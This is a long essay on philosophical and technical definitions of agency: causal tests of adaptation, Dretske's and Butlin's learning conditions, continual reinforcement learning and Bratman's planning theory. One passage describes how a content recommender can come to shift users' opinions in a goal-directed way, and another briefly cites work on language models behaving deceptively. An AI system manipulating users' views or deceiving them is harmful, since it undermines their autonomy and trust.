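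The arrow from the ice to the mouse's policy fails the condition on W. If the mouse's position had no effect on whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, because its position matters only as a means of getting the cheese. The arrow from the cheese to the policy meets both conditions. U affects nothing else in this model, so removing its effects would change nothing, and the mouse would still respond to the cheese. But if the mouse's choice no longer affected where it ended up, it would have no reason to change its policy when the cheese moved.

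A variable is a decision if its mechanism receives a terminal arrow, and a utility if its mechanism sends one. So D is a decision and U is its utility. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent. The experimenter doesn't need to know beforehand that the mouse makes a choice or wants cheese.

Unlike measures of empowerment and plasticity, this test excludes the river. Suppose floods began to refill every cut the river made in its left bank. The bed would change shape and the water would follow it, but the water would respond to any given shape exactly as before, because physics fixes that response regardless of what the cuts lead to.

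### Changes before and after training

Whether a system adapts to a change can depend on whether the change comes before or after the system is built or trained. Suppose someone alters a heater so that it cools the room. A thermostat already on the wall will still turn the heater on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the altered heater, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat alone is not an agent, but that the thermostat together with the process that created it is.

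"Discovering Agents" applies the same test to reinforcement learning. If experimenters change the environment before training a system, the training will usually produce a different policy. If they make the change after training the system and freezing its weights, the policy will generally stay the same. The training process is therefore an agent, but the trained policy usually is not. The AlphaGo network, which people readily describe as wanting to win, would presumably fail the test once its weights were frozen, because it would keep playing for more territory even if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won.

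Kenton and colleagues regard this result as an insight, because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them, though it may seem unhelpful to someone who wants to know about the trained system itself. Tom Everitt, one of the paper's authors, writes in a comment on the online post *Discovering Agents* (zac_kenton, 2022) that the thermostat inherits its agency from its designers. A spinal reflex is similar, because it would be different if humans had evolved in a different world. Everitt contrasts these cases with "proper agents" such as humans, who can adapt to a new environment without evolving again.

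The difference is partly one of timescale. In a post in the series *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues compare a person who notices the cold and puts on a coat with a species that evolves warmer fur over many generations. Both adapt to the cold, but only the person does so as an individual.

A system with frozen weights can still pass the test after training if it responds to what has happened so far. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a bandit algorithm, a program that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payouts. Its code stays fixed, but its choice in round two depends on what it received in round one, so changing the payouts changes its later choices. If the graph omits the variables for round one, the influence that passed through them appears as a direct arrow from the payouts to the program's way of choosing. The method then correctly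 finds a decision and a utility.

The same can be true of a language model. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) base their notion of "functional agency" on the causal definition. They require a system to generate actions toward an objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They say that language models adapt to the conversation so far without changing their internal parameters, whereas a thermostat does not adapt at all. *Causal Retention in Interactive Agents* (2026) shows how stored information can contribute. Its system used a frozen language model to propose actions, and some versions updated a memory only after observing what an action did. The paper attributes the advantage of those versions to the memory update.

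Whether such a system "adapts its policy" depends on what counts as the policy. If the policy is the complete rule that gives an action for every possible history, frozen weights fix it permanently. If it is the system's way of acting from now on, given its history so far, it can change while the weights stay the same. The bandit algorithm adapts its policy only in the second sense. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by giving an agent a "policy generator", which works out what to do from goals, observations, memory and available capabilities. The paper does not count a Kubernetes operator, a program that keeps other software in a prescribed state, as an agent, because the operator's policy is fixed.

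### Does a lasting effect matter to the system?

A system that adapts to some effects of its actions may still ignore the lasting ones. For example, a machine might start in a state called Low and have two options at each step. "Take" gives a reward of 1 and leaves the machine in Low. "Build" gives no reward and moves the machine to a state called High, where it receives a reward of 3 at every later step whatever it does.

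Let γ be the discount factor. The two plans are worth

always take: 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 / (1 − γ)

build at once: 0 + 3γ + 3γ² + … = 3γ / (1 − γ)

Building is better when 3γ is greater than 1, so the best choice switches at a discount factor of one third. Taking for a while and building later is never better than the best of these two plans.

| Discount factor | Always take | Build at once | Best choice |
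|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 27 | Build |
| 1/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | Either |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.75 | Take |

If building no longer moves the machine from Low to High but still gives a reward of 0, each step spent building only loses the reward of 1 that taking would have given. Taking is then best at every discount factor. A machine with a discount factor of 0.9 will switch from building to taking if it learns of this change, while a machine with a discount factor of 0.2 was already taking and will continue to do so.

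Both machines maximise their expected utility perfectly, before and after the cut. Their actions also have the same possible effects. In Low, each machine can make a lasting change that later raises its pay, and the two have equal empowerment. But the lasting effect of building changes only what the patient machine does. A system can therefore maximise expected utility perfectly and be able to produce a given lasting effect without being sensitive to that effect. Anyone who thinks agency requires such sensitivity has to add it as a further condition.

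The causal test can check for this condition if the experimenter intervenes on the right mechanism, which here is the link from "build" to High, and holds everything else fixed. The impatient machine fails this particular test but is still an agent under the general definition, because it would start building if building yielded 2 immediately.

The impatient machine's indifference to lasting effects is also limited. If High gave a reward of 6 at every step instead of 3, building would be worth 1.5 to the machine and taking would still be worth 1.25, so it would build. If the link were then cut, it would go back to taking. One failed test therefore shows only that this effect, at this size, makes no difference to the machine's choice. Only a machine with a discount factor of 0 ignores every later reward.

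The timing of the change also matters. Suppose the patient machine learns to build, and the experimenter freezes its response to Low before cutting the link. It will then build at every step and earn nothing, although always taking would be worth 10. The machine is no longer sensitive to the lasting effect, even though the training process that produced its behaviour was.

Kenton and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a system that recommends content to people. An earlier proposal aimed to stop such systems from pushing users toward extreme views, which can make their clicks easier to predict. It would reward the system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, which was supposed to remove any incentive to change those opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly build such a model from past clicks. If people began to react differently to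 recommended content, the data would change, and so would the predictions and the system's policy. On this reading, the system adapts to how its recommendations change people's opinions, which suggests that it is influencing them in a goal-directed way. If the predictions came from another procedure, this path might not exist. The proposal's original diagram did not distinguish the two cases, but a graph with mechanisms shows whether the path is present.

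### Experiments that nobody can carry out

The test is often impractical because it requires changing how the world works in a way the system can respond to. This is easy with people, who can be told about the change, and fairly easy with small programs in a simulation. It takes a lot of compute if each change means retraining a large neural network, and it is impossible with a spinal reflex, because the evolution that produced the reflex can't be rerun.

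A negative result is also hard to interpret. If the mouse keeps going right after the ice changes, it may not want the cheese, or it may not have noticed the change or worked out how to respond. Kenton and colleagues' proof that their method gives the correct graph assumes, among other things, that every agent responds optimally to every intervention. Real animals and programs will often respond less than optimally.

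The number of experiments can also become very large. When asked in the comments on zac_kenton's post, Kenton estimated that the work required would grow with the square of the number of variables, though he had not considered it in detail. The number of pairs does grow that way, but to rule out an arrow between two variables, the procedure as written must also try every combination of values for the others. With twenty variables of two values each, this means 262,144 combinations for a single pair. According to the paper, faster procedures exist but usually require further assumptions. Everitt replied that the work is valuable mainly for clarifying concepts, so it hardly matters whether the algorithms are practical.

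Researchers can run more limited interventions on language-model agents. Jia (2026), in *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, altered prompts and stored information, such as memories and plans, and checked whether the agents' final actions changed accordingly. Such an experiment can show that a stored plan controls what an agent does, but it does not directly show whether the agent would act differently if its actions had different effects. Jia does not claim that the models have agency.

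Even a successful test would not establish agency under every definition. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) defines agency as behaviour driven by an objective that belongs to the system itself. When experimenters give a language model an objective and it behaves deceptively in response, the objective may come entirely from outside the model. The causal definition does not settle whether the objective must be the system's own. Miehling and colleagues accept this limitation because their functional agency concerns a system's freedom to choose the means to a goal, not the goal itself. An enactive critic would say that the choice of goal is the most important part of agency.

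### Who chooses the variables?

The method also depends on someone dividing a physical system into ordinary variables and mechanisms. In the comments on the same post, Ryan Carey argues that the paper gives no formal way to do this. He doubts that there is an objectively right answer to whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, or whether an ant's decision to fight involves any representation of saving its queen. Everitt replies that repetition provides a natural division, as it does for the bandit algorithm, where the mechanisms emerge from many rounds of the same game. This works less well for events that happen only once. The later paper by MacDermott, Everitt and colleagues lists the need to label variables by hand and the restriction to yes-or-no verdicts as drawbacks of the 2022 method.

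Even after the variables are labelled, the result depends on which ones the modeller has included. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer and the correctness of its reading. If a model includes all three, the blueprint is a decision and correctness is the utility. If it leaves out only the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If it leaves out only correctness, the thermometer becomes the utility. They find each description reasonable, since someone chose the blueprint to get a certain kind of thermometer that would read correctly.

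The number of agents identified can also depend on how detailed the model is. In one common design for reinforcement learning, a critic estimates the reward for each action and an actor uses that estimate to choose an action. With a detailed model of this system, the method identifies two agents, because the actor aims for a high estimate and the critic aims for an accurate one. With a coarser model, it identifies one agent pursuing reward. The method can also merge separate agents. When a human and a robot share a utility, it assigns all their decisions to a single agent, an error that Kenton and colleagues hope to correct in later work.

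The paper allows that the level of detail in the choice of variables may determine whether the method finds any agent at all, which would be a more serious problem. In the comments on his post, Kenton says he expects the presence of agency to be robust to such changes but has no results to show it.

The choice of variables limits which effects an experimenter can test. If a model of the Low and High machine records only each action and the pay at that step, it has no variable for High. The experimenter then has no link to cut, and the patient machine appears to give up a payment of 1 for nothing.

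## Learning from consequences as a condition of agency

A thermostat turns the heating on because people built it to do so. A bird that has learned to peck at red food pellets does so because the ones it ate earlier tasted good. Several philosophers think that what a system does is its own action only if it learned to behave that way. Unlike the causal definition, this condition depends on a system's history, so it can distinguish between two systems that would respond to every change in the same way.

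### Dretske's account

The philosopher Fred Dretske set out the best-known version of the view that agency requires learning from consequences in *Explaining Behavior* (1988), and later applied it to machines, plants and animals. He begins with a puzzle about reasons. In *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, Ludwig (1993) gives the example of raising his arm to turn on his computer. Events in his nerves and muscles presumably explain why the arm moved, so it is unclear what is left for his desire to explain.

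Dretske answers by distinguishing two kinds of cause. A triggering cause is the event that sets off a response on a particular occasion. A structuring cause is whatever set the system up to respond in that way to that kind of event. When a room cools, a metal strip in the thermostat bends and closes a circuit, and the heating comes on. The drop in temperature is the triggering cause, and the structuring cause is the work of the electrician who wired the strip to the heating. If she had wired it to a doorbell, the same drop in temperature would have rung the bell. Dretske thinks reasons are structuring causes. Nerve signals make a person's arm move, and the person's reasons help explain why those signals produce that movement rather than another.

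| Case | What triggers the response | What set up the connection |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Cold air bends a metal strip | An electrician's wiring |
| Scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer | An internal state that varies with the season | Natural selection among the plant's ancestors |
| Bird that eats red pellets | A visual state that red pellets produce | The bird's own experience of eating them |

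Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, sums up Dretske's view in three conditions. An output of a system is an action if it comes about by a route that meets all of them:

- Some internal state of the system is correlated with a feature of its environment.
- The system learns to produce this kind of output when it is in that state.
- It learns to do so partly because of the correlation.

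The bird meets these conditions. While exploring, it pecks at various things, and the red ones turn out to be good to eat. The food strengthens the connection between the visual state and pecking. If the visual state had come and gone at random, pecking in that state would have brought no more food than pecking at any other time, and the connection would not have formed. What the state indicates therefore helps explain why it now causes the bird to peck. Dretske concludes that the state represents red pellets, that being in it means believing that a red pellet is there, and that this belief governs the bird's behaviour.

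Daniel Dennett objected that it is unclear why learning has to set up the connection, since evolution or a designer could do the same. Godfrey-Smith (2018) explains in *Towers and Trees* that Dennett treats natural selection and learning as versions of one process of generating variants and testing them. In Dennett's terms, Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and selection, while Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error during their lives. If the two processes differ only in timescale, some further feature of learning is needed to explain why it alone produces agents.

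Butlin mentions the reply that thermostats and the scarlet gilia would count as agents without the learning requirement, but he finds it unsatisfying because it assumes that they are not agents, which is what Dretske has to defend. Dretske's defenders do better to ask whose internal states explain the connection between internal state and behaviour. Suppose a scarlet gilia grows in a greenhouse where its internal state has never matched the season. That state is still connected to the colour of its flowers, because the plant inherited the connection from ancestors whose internal states did match the season. The bird has its connection because its own visual states matched the presence of red pellets. This difference is real, but it may not settle which of them acts, because animals also seem to act on inherited urges.

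The learning condition does not exclude plants as a group. In *Are Plants Cognitive*, Segundo Ortin and Calvo dispute the claim that plants are hard-wired and cite evidence of plant learning and memory. If they are right, some plants may meet Dretske's conditions even though the scarlet gilia's change of colour does not. Dretske himself was more sceptical about machines than his conditions require. Butlin notes that in 1993 Dretske called genuine artificial intelligence impossible, arguing that nothing artificial can be a product of learning, although he had discussed learning in neural networks in his 1988 book.

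### No agency without learning

In *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, Räz (2016) argues that agency requires learning because it requires control. On his account, an agent controls what it does only if the mechanism behind its behaviour belongs to it. Räz argues that a system can come to own such a mechanism only by learning, which means acting on the world and registering how the world responds. He accepts that, on this view, people are not agents at birth.

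He explores the thesis with projective simulation, a simple kind of reinforcement learner that the physicist Hans Briegel and others developed. In the "invasion game", an attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right and then moves one step in that direction. A defender blocks the attack by moving the same way, but at the start it has no information about what the arrows mean. It stores a weight h for each pairing of an arrow s with a move a, and chooses each move with probability

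p(a | s) = h(s, a) / the sum of h(s, a′) over both moves a′

All the weights start at 1, so the first choice is a coin toss. After each round, every weight changes as follows:

new h = h − f × (h − 1) + r

Here r is 1 if the defender just used that pairing and it blocked the attack, and 0 otherwise. The forgetting rate f pulls all the weights back toward 1. Without forgetting, one success raises the probability of the right move from 1/2 to 2/3, and eight successes raise it to 9/10.

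Räz contrasts this learning defender with two others. One has the correct responses built in and blocks every attack. The other always moves at random and blocks half of them. In his view, neither is an agent, because the designers control everything the first does and chance controls the second. He does not count the learning defender's earliest moves as actions either, since they come from the designers' settings and a random choice. After training, its weights reflect its interactions with the attacker, so he regards the weights as the defender's own rudimentary reasons and its later moves as rudimentary actions.

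After 250 rounds, the arrows reverse their meaning. The wired-in defender goes from blocking every attack to blocking none, permanently. The success rate of one version of the learning defender falls from over 90 per cent to under 10 per cent, then recovers fully. Forgetting helps it recover. Without forgetting, a pairing that had succeeded 100 times would have a weight of 101 against 1, so after the reversal the defender would make the newly correct move only about once in 102 attempts. However, while the arrows keep their meaning, a defender that forgets never becomes quite as reliable as one that doesn't.

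Räz adds a practical argument from a maze in which the learner receives a reward only when it reaches the goal. Training reduces the number of steps it needs from several hundred to about 15, and the shortest path takes 14. A six-by-nine grid in which each cell may be open or a wall has 2^54 possible arrangements, or about 18 quadrillion, so a program that stored the best path for every one would need an enormous memory. But this shows only that designers cannot store every answer, since a program with a map and a general method for finding short paths could solve each new maze without storing answers or learning.

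One can also doubt that learning gives a system control. Whoever decides which moves earn a reward determines what the defender will end up doing almost as firmly as an engineer who wires in the responses. Räz concedes that the outcome of such simple learning is predictable and that the designers still choose the learning rule. He thinks this makes the defender's agency very limited, and that more flexible learners have more agency. One improved version can add new categories to its own network. If every arrow comes in a colour it has never seen, it can learn to ignore colour and follow the direction, while the basic version treats each arrow as entirely new and keeps guessing.

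This example makes agency depend partly on a system's surroundings, as it does in Franklin and Graesser's definition. If the colours are always new, Räz counts the basic version only as a "potential agent", because it could learn if they repeated. He likewise concludes that a slow system never acts if the world changes before it can learn anything, even if a faster system with the same responses does act. It seems odd to say that someone who never keeps up with events has done nothing, rather than that they did everything too late.

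### An agent's own history

*Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) argues that an agent's past must influence its goals as well as its behaviour. The account has three factors. An agent's accessible history is what it has learned and achieved as an individual. Its adaptive repertoire is the set of ways it can interact with its surroundings, which can grow as it learns. Its external environment is everything outside it. These factors must always influence what the agent does and which goals it forms, and its actions and goals must in turn change them. This is a threshold account, so a system that lacks any part of this loop is not an agent.

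Every self-driven system starts with goals that a designer or nature gave it, but van Lier and Muñoz-Gil require an agent to develop new ones. For example, a capuchin monkey that learns to crack open food with a stone may start trying to crack open anything it finds. They think single-celled organisms can regulate themselves but are not agents, because a cell's responses seem to depend on what kind of cell it is and not on what it has learned. Their view therefore excludes bacteria, which enactive writers use as a standard example of agents.

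Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded in 2024 that language models were not yet agents, even with tools attached. Such systems could work for long periods without help, but people still prescribed what they did and how. The closest candidates were the "generative agents" that Joon Sung Park and colleagues built in 2023. These are characters in a simulated town, each run by a language model that records events, retrieves relevant memories, summarises them and makes plans. When one character organised a Valentine's party on the researchers' instructions, some of the others accepted invitations and changed their plans for the day. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil think these characters fit their account within the simulation, although Park and colleagues do not claim the characters have genuine agency.

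Another system, Coscientist, could act in the real world. It used a language model to search the web, read documentation, run code and operate laboratory equipment, and it carried out chemical reactions. But it had only those four tools and kept nothing from one experiment to the next. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil suggested that a system that had both kinds of ability and could also write its own new tools would be a potential agent, and they expected one fairly soon.

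Their account requires less than Dretske's in one respect, because a past event can influence a system that has learned nothing from the consequences of its actions. A character can remember an invitation and go to the party without having learned that accepting invitations turns out well. The requirement of new goals must therefore exclude most of the systems that merely keep records, but it is hard to apply. The monkey that hits everything with a stone may have a new goal, or it may have found a new way to pursue its old goal of getting food.

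### Learning what actions lead to

Butlin thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His counterexample is AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. During training, the network assigns probabilities to the categories, receives the correct label, and adjusts its weights to make that label more likely next time. Some pattern of activity in the network comes to correlate with pictures of pandas, and because of this correlation, the network learns to output "panda" when that pattern occurs. AlexNet thus meets all three conditions, but it does not seem to pursue any goal. It has a function, but so does a heart, which is not an agent.

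AlexNet used supervised learning, in which the feedback gives the correct output for each input, and the system's output does not affect which input comes next. A reinforcement learner receives only a reward and an observation of the new situation, which its own action helped bring about. To do well, it has to learn which actions lead to situations where it can get more reward.

Butlin explains how this happens with Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after taking action a in situation s. After each action, the learner moves this estimate some way in the direction of the error

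R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, and Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the new situation.

For example, a learner might start in a room where it can take a coin worth 1, which ends the game, or go through a door for no reward. Behind the door is a chest worth 10, and opening it also ends the game. All the estimates start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and each update halves the error. The first time the learner goes through the door, its estimate for the door stays at 0. When it opens the chest, the error is 10, so the estimate for the chest rises to 5. The next time it goes through the door, the error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the learner now favours the door because it leads to the chest.

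Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value and makes it the core of his definition of agency. On his account, an entity is an agent if and only if it produces some of its outputs selectively in response to its inputs, through a process that includes learning and is sensitive to instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs and must tend to increase some form of feedback over a whole episode of interaction. In the talk *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada likewise takes reinforcement learning to be the basis for agency in artificial systems.

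The definition does not depend on a particular algorithm. The R-Max algorithm learns a table of which situations each action leads to and looks several steps ahead before choosing. Monte Carlo control averages the total reward that followed each action in earlier episodes, without representing where the action leads. Butlin counts systems of both kinds as agents because the consequences of their past actions shape what they do later.

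He excludes planning programs that receive a finished model of the world from a programmer, because they do not learn. He also excludes language models trained only to predict the next word. Their outputs become inputs only in use, not during training, so they could not have learned to choose a word for what it would make possible later. A chatbot that could predict how a person would respond and evaluate where the conversation might go could choose its words this way.

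More surprisingly, he holds that bandit algorithms, which pass Kenton and colleagues' causal test, are generally not agents, because their choices do not change the state of the environment and so give them nothing to exploit. Yet a good bandit algorithm sometimes tries an option that looks worse to learn more about it, giving up some reward now to choose better later. That choice has instrumental value, although it affects the program's information rather than the options.

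Butlin also considers a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's behaviour in every situation. He denies that the copy is an agent, because its training compared its outputs with the right answers and was never sensitive to their consequences. The instrumental value of the original's behaviour explains the copy's behaviour only indirectly, by explaining the examples the copy learned from. Butlin would count only the original as an agent even if the two networks ended up with identical weights.

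### Having learned and still learning

Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman thought experiment illustrates the same point with a person. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, produces an exact physical duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and goes to Davidson's house. He has learned nothing, because he did not exist a minute ago. Davidson held that Swampman would have no thoughts, and Butlin accepts that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

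Most people would probably say that Swampman, a perfect physical duplicate of Donald Davidson, acts when he opens the front door. Kasirzadeh and McGeer, in *Intelligent capacities in artificial systems*, support part of this intuition. They hold that agents normally acquire abilities through practice, by trying things and adjusting their behaviour in response to feedback. But they also hold that an ability consists in how a creature is physically made, so a perfect duplicate would have the same abilities at once. They warn against making too much of this, because the abilities of living things fade without practice. Like Davidson, Swampman would have to keep speaking French to stay good at it, and he would begin to build up a history of learning as soon as he started.

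Butlin requires a history mainly because it can explain where norms come from. A heart can fail at pumping blood because natural selection preserved hearts that pumped it. Similarly, reinforcement learning preserves behaviour that leads to reward, so later behaviour can succeed or fail by that standard. But some things persist because of their effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons everyone who tries to mend it, but poisoning people is not the leak's function. Butlin follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea in counting natural selection and learning from feedback as processes that do produce functions.

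Unless norms must come from the past, this gives no reason to deny that Swampman acts. Enactive writers trace norms to the body's needs instead. Swampman will starve if he does not eat, so he has something to succeed or fail at from the first moment.

Innate behaviour raises a more ordinary problem for the condition. A spider can build its first web without practice, and it seems to be doing something rather than undergoing it. If every action must come from learning, building the first web is not an action, but building a later one might be if experience had changed how the spider did it. Räz could reply that the spider does not own the mechanism that builds the first web, but the spider seems just as active both times.

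A reinforcement learner with frozen weights raises the opposite problem from Swampman, because it has learned but can no longer learn. On one view Butlin describes, agents are systems with the capacity to learn what their actions lead to, so an untrained learner is already an agent and freezing its weights ends its agency. Butlin prefers a second view, on which agents are systems whose outputs have the right history. The learner then becomes an agent gradually during training and remains one afterwards.

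| Case | Has it learned from consequences? | Can it still learn? | Verdict if history matters | Verdict if capacity matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learner before training | No | Yes | Not yet an agent | Agent |
| The same learner after training, still learning | Yes | Yes | Agent | Agent |
| The same learner with frozen weights | Yes | No | Agent | No longer an agent |
| Supervised copy with frozen weights | No | No | Not an agent | Not an agent |
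| Swampman on his first day | No | Yes | Not at first | Agent |

Butlin defends his choice by arguing that an account of agents should start from an account of actions, since not everything an agent produces is an action. He distinguishes actions from other outputs by what caused them. An account could require the system to reason just before it acts, instead of requiring a long history, but Butlin objects that this would not separate AlexNet from a reinforcement learner such as DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the screen and the score. Neither network reasons much before it produces an output.

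Human cases also suggest that an agent need not still be learning. Someone who has lost the ability to form lasting memories acts when she makes tea the way she learned as a child. If someone moves the kettle and she keeps reaching for its old place, she is still acting, but on outdated information. A defender with frozen weights would similarly keep making the wrong move after the arrows reversed. Räz's position on this defender is less clear. The defender acquired its mechanism by learning, which is his requirement for ownership, but he also says that a real learner's mechanism must be able to change.

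### Is a learner only a fixed rule?

The distinction between learning and following a rule faces a mathematical objection. Räz considers another hard-wired defender, which keeps making the same move in response to an arrow as long as the move works, and switches after a failure. It copes with the reversal of the arrows at least as well as the learner does, and its moves depend on its past. Räz still denies that it is an agent. Its designers settled in advance how it would respond to every possible history, so he compares it to a database.

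But the same is true of the learning defender. Its starting weights and update rule determine the probability of each move after every possible history. For example, if there is no forgetting and the defender has seen one right arrow, moved right and blocked the attack, it will move right at the next right arrow with a probability of 2/3. Anyone could list these probabilities for every history before the game began, and the list would stay the same even as the weights changed during the game.

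The point applies to any learner. Together, its initial state and its learning rule amount to a single function

λ: histories → probabilities of actions

which stays the same however much the system learns. From the outside, then, "learning" may be just one way to describe a fixed rule that takes the past into account. Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, build this into their framework. They define an agent as such a function and see no real distinction between an agent and a policy.

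They rescue the idea of learning by comparing the function with a chosen set of simpler behaviours, which they call a basis. Each base behaviour is itself a rule from histories to action probabilities. A learning rule σ picks one of them for each history. A basis generates an agent λ if some learning rule makes

λ(h) = σ(h)(h)

for every history h that can actually occur. In other words, at each point the agent does what the base behaviour that σ has picked would do. For a neural network, each possible setting of the weights could be a base behaviour, and the training method would be the learning rule.

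Abel and colleagues then describe learning as a search among the base behaviours. The search can stop if, after some possible history, the agent matches one base behaviour for ever, whatever happens next. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (2025) similarly says that an agent stops learning when it permanently adopts a fixed base behaviour. A continual learning agent is one that the basis generates and that never settles on one base behaviour. A problem is one of continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it are continual learning agents.

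### A choice whose better option keeps changing

A machine with two arms illustrates the definition. At any time, one arm gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, and after each pull there is a one in ten chance that the rewards swap. The player sees only the reward from the arm it pulled. The basis contains two behaviours, "always pull left" and "always pull right".

Each base behaviour earns 0.5 per pull in the long run, because each arm is the better one half of the time. A player that stays with an arm after a reward of 1 and switches after a reward of 0 earns 0.9 per pull on average after the first. The better arm always gives 1 and the other gives 0, so each reward shows the player which arm was better on that pull, and that arm is still better on the next pull nine times out of ten. No player can do better with the same information.

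The player that stays or switches never settles on one arm, because a reward of 0 is always possible and makes it switch. If a player has any chance of settling permanently, its expected average falls below 0.9, because it would average only 0.5 per pull after settling. All the best players therefore keep switching forever, so this is a continual learning problem by the definition.

Abel and colleagues ran a similar but larger experiment. At each step, their environment had a 0.001 probability of switching among ten Markov decision processes. They compared two versions of Q-learning, averaging the results of each over 250 runs. One kept adjusting its estimates by the same proportion of the error, while the other made smaller and smaller adjustments until it stopped learning. The version that kept learning earned more reward, which they call unsurprising.

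In the two-armed example, the basis determines whether the player is learning and whether the problem is a continual learning problem. Suppose "stay after a payment, switch after a 0" becomes a third base behaviour. The machine and the player are unchanged, but the player that follows this rule now matches a single base behaviour from the beginning, so it no longer counts as learning. The problem is no longer a continual learning problem either, because one of its best players has nothing left to search for.

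| Player | Average pay per pull | If the basis is "always left" and "always right" | If the basis also contains the stay-or-switch rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls left | 0.5 | Not learning | Not learning |
| Alternates between the arms, whatever they pay | 0.5 | Learns for ever | Learns for ever |
| Stays after a payment, switches after a 0 | 0.9 | Learns for ever | Not learning |

A further problem is that the definition does not require learning from consequences, because it allows a learning rule to pick base behaviours for any reason or none. The alternating player ignores the rewards from the arms, but it counts as a continual learner because it never settles on one base behaviour. Even the player that always pulls left can qualify. Suppose one base behaviour pulls left on odd turns and right on even turns, and another does the opposite. A player that starts with the first and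 switches between them every turn always pulls left, but never settles on either.

Abel and colleagues prove that such redescription is always possible. For any agent in any environment, infinitely many bases generate the agent without containing it. Apart from one special case, any continual learning problem also stops being one under some other choice of basis. They deny that this makes the definition empty, and conjecture that every definition of learning or convergence must depend on some arbitrary point of reference. They also argue that the choice is rarely arbitrary in practice, because engineers have already chosen a network of a certain size and a method for adjusting its weights, within limits of memory and computing power.

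That is a good answer for engineers who need to know whether to keep adjusting a particular network. It is less useful for deciding whether a given system is an agent, because the answer depends on the chosen basis. A system with frozen weights has stopped learning if the basis consists of all the settings of a network's weights, but if the basis consists of simple reactions to the latest observation, the same system may go on learning forever, as long as it responds to what happened earlier. Abel and colleagues also prove that no procedure can decide, for every agent, environment and basis, whether the agent might settle. Watching a system for a finite time cannot show that it will never settle.

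Dretske and Butlin can meet the fixed-rule challenge in another way, because their conditions concern what happens inside a system as well as how its outputs depend on its history. Eating red pellets physically changed the connections in the bird's brain. A machine that looked up its responses in a complete list of possible histories could behave exactly the same way without any such change. But this answer requires distinguishing a system's mechanism from the temporary states it works on. The player that stays or switches has to store which arm to pull next. Each payment of 0 changes the player's mechanism if this stored fact is part of it, but if the fact is only a temporary state that the mechanism works on, the player has followed the same rule all along.

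## Plans, memory and being the same agent over time

A system can learn from a mistake only if the system that made it is the one that later changes. Similarly, a money pump exploits a chooser only if the same chooser makes every trade. Both ideas assume that a series of actions can belong to one agent, but neither explains what makes them belong to it. People usually rely on the body to judge whether someone is the same person. A language-model agent may restart from saved files several times a week and share its weights with thousands of other copies, so it is less clear what has to persist for it to remain the same agent.

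### Plans that settle later choices

On one view, plans connect an agent's actions over time. The philosopher Michael Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), asks why people form intentions about the future instead of leaving every decision to the last moment. He answers that people often lack time to think when they have to act, and that they need to coordinate what they do with other people and with their own other activities.

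His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention settles whether he will go, but he still has to work out how to get to the airport. He also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, which rules out the afternoon limousine before he has considered its merits. After the meeting he can still take a cab or a bus, and he chooses by weighing speed and convenience against cost. That choice depends on his beliefs and desires, but his earlier plans determined which options he would weigh.

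Intentions also have to resist reconsideration. If a man reopened his travel plans every hour, they would save him no time and his wife could not arrange to meet him. Suppose a woman has decided to go to the theatre and then hears about a string quartet playing the same evening. If she thought again, she might still choose the theatre, or she might choose the quartet but lose more by rethinking than she gained from the change. If she would enjoy the quartet 5 units more, but would lose 8 units through the time spent and the disruption to her other plans, she does better not to reconsider. She cannot do this calculation every time, because it also takes effort, so she relies on habits about when to reconsider. Bratman counts such habits as reasonable if their expected long-term effect on the satisfaction of her rational desires is good enough.

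An intention, unlike momentary beliefs and desires, can therefore make it reasonable for her to go to the theatre even though she would reasonably have chosen the quartet if she had started from scratch. Davidson compared an intention about the future to an interim report on what seems best so far, and Bratman thinks this comparison hides the pressure to stick to a decision.

Bratman (2017), in *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, connects plans with identity. Today's plan refers back to yesterday's and forward to tomorrow's, which creates the kind of psychological continuity that followers of John Locke think makes someone the same person over time. Bratman discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's young man, who must choose between staying with his mother and fighting with the Free French, and cannot compare the value of the two. The young man decides to stay, then changes his mind. Each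 choice expresses something he values, so he governs himself at each moment, but by switching he governs himself less well over time. Bratman does not conclude that a second agent has replaced the first. Plans help explain how well an agent governs itself over time, but something else seems to make the young man one agent even when he abandons his plan.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) turned the theory into a design for artificial agents with limited resources. The design represents beliefs, desires and intentions separately. Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Persistence, Intention, and Commitment*, defined commitment precisely by specifying when an agent may drop a goal.

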